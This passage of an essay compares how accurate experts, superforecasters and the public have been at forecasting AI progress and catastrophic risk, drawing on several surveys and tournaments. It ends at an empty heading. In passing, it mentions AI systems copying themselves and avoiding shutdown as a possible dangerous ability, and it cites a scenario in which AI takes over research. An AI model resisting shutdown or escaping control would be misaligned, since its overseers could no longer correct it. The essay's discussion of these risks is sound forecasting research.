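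Preventive action excuses a failed warning only if it could plausibly have prevented the harm. Population Connection, a campaign group, reports Ehrlich's defence that he meant his warnings to prevent horrific outcomes. He may well have meant that, but he had written that no crash programme could prevent the famines, so a successful programme would also have proved him wrong. Snow has a slightly better excuse, because he asked for a test ban. But the world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from about 20,000 in 1960 to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, so the ban can hardly explain why none went off.

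Another check is to look at places that ignored the warning. In 1976 US health officials feared a deadly influenza pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, even to countries that had vaccinated hardly anyone, so the vaccine wasn't the reason. Such comparisons are impossible when a danger threatens the whole world at once.

The fairest approach is to treat a warning as a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts. If people do act, the forecast counts as neither a success nor a failure. This removes some excellent warnings from the record, but it also removes false alarms that people acted on, and those can do a lot of harm. Dorling writes that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China.

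### No survivors to keep the record

Pinker supported his side of the bet by pointing out that doomsday predictions have all proved false. But if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to count it. Survivors will find that every past extinction warning failed whether the danger was large or small, so by Bayes' rule that record shouldn't change their estimate of the danger.

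People who warn of human extinction can't be expected to cite an earlier extinction warning that came true, because no one would have survived it. That doesn't excuse failed predictions of disasters that most people would have survived, such as Ehrlich's famines, and it isn't evidence that any extinction warning is correct. Forecasters who predict extinction can also be tested on the steps they expect to come first, if they name them.

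Some researchers think our long survival is still informative. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall noted that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million, so they concluded that the true risk is almost certainly lower. They argued that the missing record would badly distort this result only if intelligent observers needed most of that time to appear, which they thought unlikely. This upper limit applies only to dangers present throughout those 200,000 years, such as asteroids and volcanoes, and not to nuclear weapons or AI.

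### Why these cases give no hit rate

About half the warnings in the table came true, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often scientists' warnings come true. These cases are famous, and the most famous warnings tend to be those that were strikingly right or badly wrong. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings and 10 come true. If historians remember eight of those 10 and eight of the other 90, the hit rate will look like 50%. A critic who collects only the failures from the same 100 warnings could make it look like zero.

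To measure how often scientists' warnings of catastrophe came true, researchers would need a list made without looking at the outcomes, such as every warning of mass death published in *Science* or *Nature* between 1960 and 1980. They would have to record each warning's date, conditions and stated confidence before checking what happened, and do the same for reassurances. They could then compare eminent scientists with ordinary ones, which isn't possible with the famous cases because nearly everyone in them was eminent.

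## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Forecasts of AI progress, unlike the famous warnings, make it possible to compare experts with other people. Since 2016 researchers have asked AI scientists, and later superforecasters and the public, what AI systems would be able to do by certain dates, and some of those dates have passed. AI experts and superforecasters have been about equally accurate overall. On AI itself, both groups have underestimated progress in recent years, but the experts underestimated it less in the one tournament that compared them directly.

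### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a song that reaches the top forty. For each task, the researchers estimated how many years it would take before there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a leading laboratory could get AI to do it. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore 2023) checked the median answers after about six years. By Levermore's count, AI had managed ten of the tasks by then, and the researchers' probabilities had implied about nine.

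Levermore also calculated how the researchers would have scored if they had expected everything sooner or later than they did. (The table doubles the published Brier scores to fit a 0-to-2 scale, and the last two rows are added for comparison.)

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The researchers' actual dates | 0.38 |
| Every task 1.2 times sooner | 0.42 |
| Every task 1.2 times later | 0.50 |
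| Every task 1.5 times sooner | 0.52 |
| Every task 1.5 times later | 0.54 |
| Same dates, shuffled among the tasks | 0.62 |
| 50% for every task | 0.50 |
| 31% for every task (the true base rate) | 0.43 |

The researchers judged the overall pace well, since moving their dates earlier or later makes their score worse. They were worse at judging which tasks AI would manage first. Their score is only 0.05 better than the score of someone who knew the base rate but couldn't tell the tasks apart, though nobody could have known the base rate in advance. AI progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and slower at playing games and controlling robots.

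The result depends on debatable choices. Levermore thought the true number of completed tasks could be anywhere from 7 to 15, and rounded most probabilities down. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. Researchers asked for a date gave AI an even chance of writing a top-forty hit within ten years, but those asked for the probability within ten years said 27.5%. Levermore published two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that the researchers forecast AI better than anyone else would have.

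### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 to find out whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could persuade each other. Eighty-nine superforecasters and 80 domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast alone at first, then argued in teams and revised their answers. Some questions had deadlines within two or three years, and others ran to the end of the century.

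In 2025 the institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved. Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which means a random member of the more accurate group would beat a random member of the less accurate one about 55% of the time. That difference could easily be due to chance.

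Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a comparison group of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But simply assuming that nothing would change, or extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical expert or superforecaster. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits these simple methods. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still didn't beat extending the trend.

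The two groups differed more on AI. Both had forecast how well AI would do on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). They had also forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, and the Brier score if one treats each outcome as a yes-or-no question.

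| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.24 | 1.65 |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 1.13 | 1.72 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 1.67 | 1.91 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 1.17 | 1.64 |

On the olympiad question, the experts scored 2 × (1 − 0.086)² = 1.67 and the superforecasters scored 2 × (1 − 0.023)² = 1.91 (lower is better). Both groups did very badly, since a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.50. The experts' score was about an eighth lower than the superforecasters'.

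The superforecasters gave an olympiad gold medal a 1-in-43 chance, and the experts gave it about 1 in 12. The Brier score makes these forecasts look more alike than they were, and Bayes' rule captures the difference better. A listener who had thought the two groups equally likely to be the better guide to AI should now put about 79% on the experts, because they gave the gold medal 3.7 times as much probability. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives odds of 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the outcomes were independent. All four depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

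### A survey of people who expected fast progress

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Three-quarters of the 421 respondents put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, above 10%. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less.

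The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, whose members expect very fast progress themselves.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
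| Professional hacking contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The forecast for Cybench was the furthest off. Some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would avoid publicising how good their systems were at hacking.

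The respondents were worse at forecasting AI's effects in the world. The revenue question gave an out-of-date starting figure, which explains some of the error, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion. They also expected the American public to become much more concerned about technology than it did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' average Brier score was about 0.52, slightly worse than the 0.50 from saying 50% each time. The low forecast for weapons is striking because these respondents were so worried in general. Many of them doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help.

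The survey is a poor test of whether worried people forecast better, because so few respondents were unconcerned. Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group predicted higher benchmark scores. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance. Two well-known forecasters who worry about AI did well. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI timelines, came 3rd of the 421, and Peter Wildeford, who has an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, came 14th.

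### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The AI Digest survey recruited anyone interested, mainly through social media and a newsletter. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, is much closer to a test of credentials. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) looked for prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. They recruited 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly questions. In the first three surveys, the different kinds of expert gave similar forecasts, and the superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts.

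Few LEAP questions have reached their deadlines, but AI has already exceeded several of the forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a very hard programming benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the experts expected. One reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so a little luck could have changed the percentage a lot.

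### The forecast for METR's time horizon

LEAP also asked about the time horizon, a measure invented by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR records how long skilled people take on each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve that relates task length to an AI system's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon requires success four times out of five, so it is much shorter. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes.

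In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest 80% horizon any system would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every seven months, the trend METR reported in its original 2025 paper. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

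Later models are much better. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. These can't be compared directly with the LEAP forecasts, because they are 50% horizons and were measured on a new set of tasks. But METR has found that 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates. If the 80% horizon doubles every 3.6 months from May, it will be about 14 hours at the end of December, four times what the experts and superforecasters expected.

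*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time hardly depends on how one handles uncertainty about the human completion times, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing the 14-hour estimate by 2.3 still gives about six hours, so the panel's forecast was almost certainly too low.

This time, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did. The median superforecaster predicted that an AI system would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2028, while the median expert predicted 2030 and the public predicted 2037. By the same rough calculation, AI passed eight hours in about October 2026.

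The superforecasters have also raised their general expectations of AI faster than the experts have. In mid-2025 and spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where 7 is the most important technology of a decade and 8 is the most important of a century. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. The experts' advantage on the XPT's AI questions may have been temporary, since anyone who follows the news can learn that AI has been progressing faster than forecast.

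### AI and the Millennium Prize problems

In 2025 LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one at the time. The median forecast was 60%. A quarter of the experts gave a probability above 81%, and another quarter gave one below 30%.

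It took about a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. An internal AI system produced the proof, along with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, according to OpenAI (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI system Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

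The median expert's forecast of 60% has a respectable-looking Brier score of 0.32, but the score doesn't reflect how early the event came. If the chance were the same every year, 60% over 15 years would mean only about 6% in the first year. Even a forecast of 81% would mean only about 10%. Most experts presumably expected AI to improve over time, so they would have thought a solution in the first year even less likely. An expert who correctly believed that AI would solve such a problem, but expected it in the late 2030s, would have been badly wrong about the pace of progress.

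People inside the company were also surprised. OpenAI had set its system to work on all six open problems at once, and The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." Brown knew more about that system than almost anyone on the panel, yet a week before the announcement he would apparently have forecast failure too.

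### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay and AI 2027

Survey averages hide the individuals who came closest to being right. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI until 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, has one of the best-known individual records. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about the next five years. He correctly predicted that AI systems would do better by reasoning step by step, that companies would spend $100 million on training a single model and that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips.

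Kokotajlo also made mistakes in both directions. He expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero already played at a strong human level in 2022. He overestimated how far AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet into separate political territories. The essay is hard to score because it is a narrative with few probabilities. Like the famous warnings, it is well known partly because of how it turned out, so it is weaker evidence than if someone had picked him as a good forecaster in 2021, before the outcomes were known.

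In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become superhuman. It predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Readers compared its forecasts with GPT-5's results in a thread started by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The scenario had the best AI system scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, but the actual best score was 75% then and 81% at the end of the year. One of its trend lines put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but the measured record was still just over three hours in May 2026.

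In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. This surprised them, although they had helped to write the scenario. In August, their most aggressive model, based on Kokotajlo's assumptions, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. The original scenario may therefore turn out more accurate than their later, more cautious forecasts. But METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true rate were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one, so the five-month figure could easily be wrong.

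Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that forecasts have overstated AI progress. Naam compares them with what OpenAI and Google have reported about AI's performance on their own staff's work. *AI 2027* implied 80% time horizons (the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time) more than a hundred times as long as those the two companies measured. Horizons estimated from benchmark results were also too long, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Critics reply that some of the work people give to AI is impossible, which would make an 80% success rate hard to reach even on short tasks. They also say that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies.

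METR warns that its tasks are much tidier than real jobs. *AI 2027* therefore looks slightly too slow judged by the pace of research at Anthropic, and much too fast judged by reliability on everyday work at OpenAI. *AI 2027* treats the pace of research as most important, because faster research would bring superhuman AI sooner.

### Other people who worry about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both worry about AI, publicly disagreed about the olympiad question before the XPT began, so their forecasts can be compared directly with the XPT's. Christiano put the chance of AI winning gold by 2025 at about 8%, which scores 1.69, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which scores 1.41. Christiano did about as well as the XPT's experts. Yudkowsky did noticeably better than either XPT group, though he too thought a gold medal was unlikely.

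Yudkowsky's record looks worse over a longer period. Around 2001 he guessed that the AI his institute planned to build would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Other prominent people who warn about AI have also expected progress too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals are still hiring radiologists ten years later. Elon Musk, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any individual human's intelligence by the end of 2025.

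If Cotra has erred, she has predicted transformative AI too late rather than too early. In 2020 her median date for it was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. Not everyone who is worried about AI expects it to arrive soon, and some of the most careful forecasters among them have spent years moving their dates closer.

### LeCun and Marcus

Yann LeCun has been right about some important things. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning without human labels was the cake and other kinds were only the icing and the cherry. Companies now train language models in much the same way, starting with vast amounts of unlabelled text before using any human feedback.

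But LeCun badly underestimated what language models would learn. In a January 2022 interview, he said that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, and that this is so obvious nobody writes it down. He therefore thought even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

He also argued in 2023 that language models were doomed because their errors accumulate. If each word has an independent chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n words stays correct is

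P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, a thousand-word answer is almost certain to go wrong. The formula is correct, but it assumes that a system can't detect and correct its own mistakes. Under that assumption, even with an error rate of one in a million lines, a proof of 17 million lines would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of being entirely correct. Claude and Alpöge could produce such a proof because Lean rejects false steps, so the system can try again. But LeCun was criticising models that write an answer straight through, and a system that works with a proof checker is a different design.

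Gary Marcus's record on forecasts that can be checked is mixed. In March 2022 he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, shortly before several years of rapid progress. His short-range forecasts have been better. Early in 2024 he predicted that several companies would match GPT-4 that year, that nobody would solve the problem of models inventing facts, and that there would be no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. The first two were right, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. However, the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024 and mattered more than he had allowed for.

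In 2022 Marcus also offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AI would fail at least three of five tests by the end of 2029. One test is to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Another is to convert proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can verify. OpenAI's system took 17 hours to produce a verified Lean version of its Navier–Stokes proof, so AI has come close to passing that test three years early, and may have passed it already. AI seems less likely to pass the cooking test in time. Marcus could still win, because he loses only if AI passes at least three of the five.

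### Skill or a lean towards fast progress?

Since 2022, people who expected fast progress have mostly been more accurate than people who didn't. They may understand AI better, or they may expect fast progress in everything to do with AI and happened to make their forecasts during a period when that was right.

Forecasters can look skilful just because they consistently lean in the direction AI progress happens to take. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether AI will beat its previous trend, and on 80 of them it does. Someone who says 70% every time gets an average Brier score of 0.34 (lower is better), and someone who says 30% every time gets 0.82. The first looks much more skilful, although neither can tell one question from another. If AI had beaten the trend on only 20 questions, their scores would have been swapped.

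The XPT's questions about green technology provide a partial test. The experts again expected more progress than the superforecasters did, but this time that made them less accurate.

| Question for 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

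This suggests that specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, whether or not it meets those expectations. That would explain why the experts did better on AI but no better overall. It doesn't prove that the AI experts were merely optimistic about technology, because the climate experts were different people.

The AI Digest survey also gives little sign that people who expect fast progress are better forecasters. Respondents with the earliest dates for human-level AI were no more accurate than the rest, even though the questions covered AI in a year of rapid progress. Most respondents had already predicted so much progress that predicting even more did not improve accuracy.

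A general tendency to expect fast or slow progress can still reflect knowledge. Kokotajlo expected AI to keep improving because larger models had reliably done better than smaller ones, and he was right that this would continue. LeCun and Marcus expected otherwise, and their main reasons turned out to be wrong. Kokotajlo deserves credit for one good judgement about the pace of AI, made early and with reasons, but the dozens of benchmark results that followed from it shouldn't be counted as separate successes.

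Levermore's method could separate the two explanations. One could shift each forecaster's dates by the factor that gives them the best score, then compare the scores of the worried and unworried groups. If the worried group's advantage disappeared, it came from expecting faster progress. If some of it remained, they would also be better at judging which abilities arrive first. The Forecasting Research Institute could run this test on its LEAP panel, in which hundreds of people answer the same questions every month, once enough questions have resolved.

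## Whether short-range accuracy carries over to extinction forecasts

A forecaster can be good at predicting next year's benchmark scores but bad at predicting whether AI will kill everyone. Premise 3 of the argument from expertise holds only if the first skill carries over to the second. In the XPT, the same people made both kinds of forecast, and those who did well on the short-range questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than the rest. This leaves premise 3 unsupported but doesn't refute it.

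### The XPT's forecasts for 2100

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in world population to below 5,000. The table shows the median forecasts for any cause, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, alongside the institute's figures for AI alone.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
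|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

(The AI rows count only the 30 or so experts who specialised in AI.)

The disagreement about AI wasn't mainly about whether powerful systems will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high.

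The participants argued for months, with prizes for persuading others, but hardly anyone changed their forecast. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions. In his account, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he had colleagues who suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed.

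The experts were an unrepresentative sample of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that a general outlook on danger explains part of the gap.

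Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no outcome will embarrass them soon. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. But even without this bias, someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses people should make ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones.

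### How little one outcome can settle

Waiting until 2100 won't show who was right. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to have the correct figure. If humanity survives, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by

0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1

The listener's confidence in the first forecaster therefore rises from 50% to about 52%.

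The small differences add up over repeated events. A listener would need to see 32 separate worlds, each facing the same risk, survive in a row before the odds in favour of the 1% forecaster reached 20 to 1. It would take 113 such worlds to favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the AI experts' 3% by the same odds.

Scott Alexander makes a similar point in the Astral Codex Ten post. He adds that everyone in the tournament could see that humanity's survival would be little evidence for either side, so scoring them on the outcome would have given them little reason to think harder. Researchers therefore need a substitute for the outcome, and the XPT provided two: accuracy on questions that resolve soon, and skill at predicting what other forecasters will say.

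### Short-range accuracy and estimates of risk

Once 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on them with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

A null result from 169 people and 38 questions can rule out only a fairly strong relationship between short-range accuracy and extinction forecasts. If the comparison covered every participant, a measured correlation of zero would have a 95% interval from about −0.15 to 0.15. Luck also affects a score based on 38 questions, which makes any real relationship look weaker. If luck accounted for half the variation in the accuracy scores, the interval for the true correlation would widen to about ±0.21. The best forecasters evidently don't all take one side on extinction, but accuracy could still correlate with extinction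 forecasts about as strongly as it did with intelligence in the Good Judgment Project (0.22).

The result is also about what accurate forecasters believe, and nobody knows whether they are right. Suppose the true risk of extinction from AI were 1%, which lies between the two groups' medians. If the most accurate forecasters all said about 1%, while the least accurate were too high as often as too low, accuracy and risk estimates would be uncorrelated even though short-range skill had carried over perfectly. One could look for this by checking whether estimates vary less among the most accurate forecasters than among the least accurate.

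Another weakness is that the 38 questions covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so forecasting hydrogen prices well improved a person's overall score. On the AI questions alone, the experts did better than the superforecasters, and they were also more worried. This slightly favours the worried side, but the two groups differed in many other ways.

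People with good forecasting records also disagree with each other. In the summer of 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of a global catastrophe this century at 30%, while the XPT's superforecasters gave 9% on a very similar question. Alexander suspects that Metaculus attracts people who already worry about such risks, which would be another case of a group being selected by its members' conclusions.

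The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would be strong evidence that the experts had judged the speed of AI progress better. But the survey after the tournament suggests that most of the disagreement about extinction has other causes.

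### Reciprocal scoring

The other substitute, reciprocal scoring, rewards people for predicting each other's forecasts, so nobody has to wait for the event. An organiser divides good forecasters into separate teams and pays each person according to how close their answer comes to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to match its median is to do the same.

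*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the theory with three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. A lazy guess is zero, a quick web search gives 100 million, and careful modelling gives 500 million. They win a prize only if all three give the same figure. Any of these answers is stable once everyone gives it, because a person who switches alone loses the prize. But if one of them, Anna, always does the careful modelling and the other two know this, they can win only by doing it too.

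To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. They offered one group prizes for accuracy, a second group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third group prizes awarded at random. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the third group's average, so lower is better.

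| Basis of the prizes | Median error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Random draw | −0.34 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring on this measure. On a second measure, which accounted for the whole range of values people thought likely, ordinary scoring did slightly better.

In the XPT, participants gave their own long-range forecasts and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast. Those who predicted others' forecasts best gave lower estimates of every risk. In the top fifth on this task, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among five experts, far below the medians for their whole groups.

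People with good reciprocal scores, meaning those who accurately predict what others will say, arguably deserve more weight. Such predictions require understanding other people's arguments, and someone who badly misjudges informed opinion may have overlooked the reasons behind it. There is also evidence that people with good reciprocal scores are more accurate on short-range questions.

The case against seems stronger to me when stated about the XPT in particular.

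The superforecasters scored higher than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

Participants may also have scored well because they held common opinions. Most people assume that others think somewhat as they do, and the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Someone with a low estimate would tend to guess low for the others too, which was often right because the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. If the organisers had recruited mainly from the summit of AI safety leaders, whose median was 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, the same scoring rule would probably have given the best scores to people with high estimates.

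Reciprocal scoring also gives people a reason to ignore what only they know. Karger and colleagues address this by using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But this doesn't help with confidential results from inside an AI company, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out a related problem, that good forecasters who expect poor answers from the rest will give poor answers themselves.

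Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call measures such as reciprocal scores "silver-standard" and advise treating them warily until they prove useful, for example by predicting real outcomes. Nobody has yet shown that reciprocal scores predict accuracy over decades, so the low estimates from the XPT forecasters who scored best on them are only weak evidence that the risk is low.

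### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

The XPT's organisers wondered whether a smaller, more focused debate would do better. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers (Forecasting Research Institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024).

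| Median estimate | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| At the end | 20% | 0.12% |

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Misunderstanding therefore can't explain much of the gap. The sceptics had little to do with even the worried group's small shift. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

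Participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The answer to a single question could still change one person's estimate a lot. For example, someone at 25% might expect to drop to 6.2% if a certain event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. If they give the event a 20% chance, the weighted average of the two estimates is still 25%. The institute notes that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find one question that would settle it, because they would probably disagree less already if such a question existed.

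Both sides thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (88% for the worried group and 90% for the sceptics). They disagreed more about when AI would replace humanity as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

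Much of the remaining disagreement was about how to reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after people arrived. Forecasting tournaments don't measure either starting point, which may be why people with good records on short-range questions can still disagree about extinction.

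### LEAP's forecasts of AI disasters

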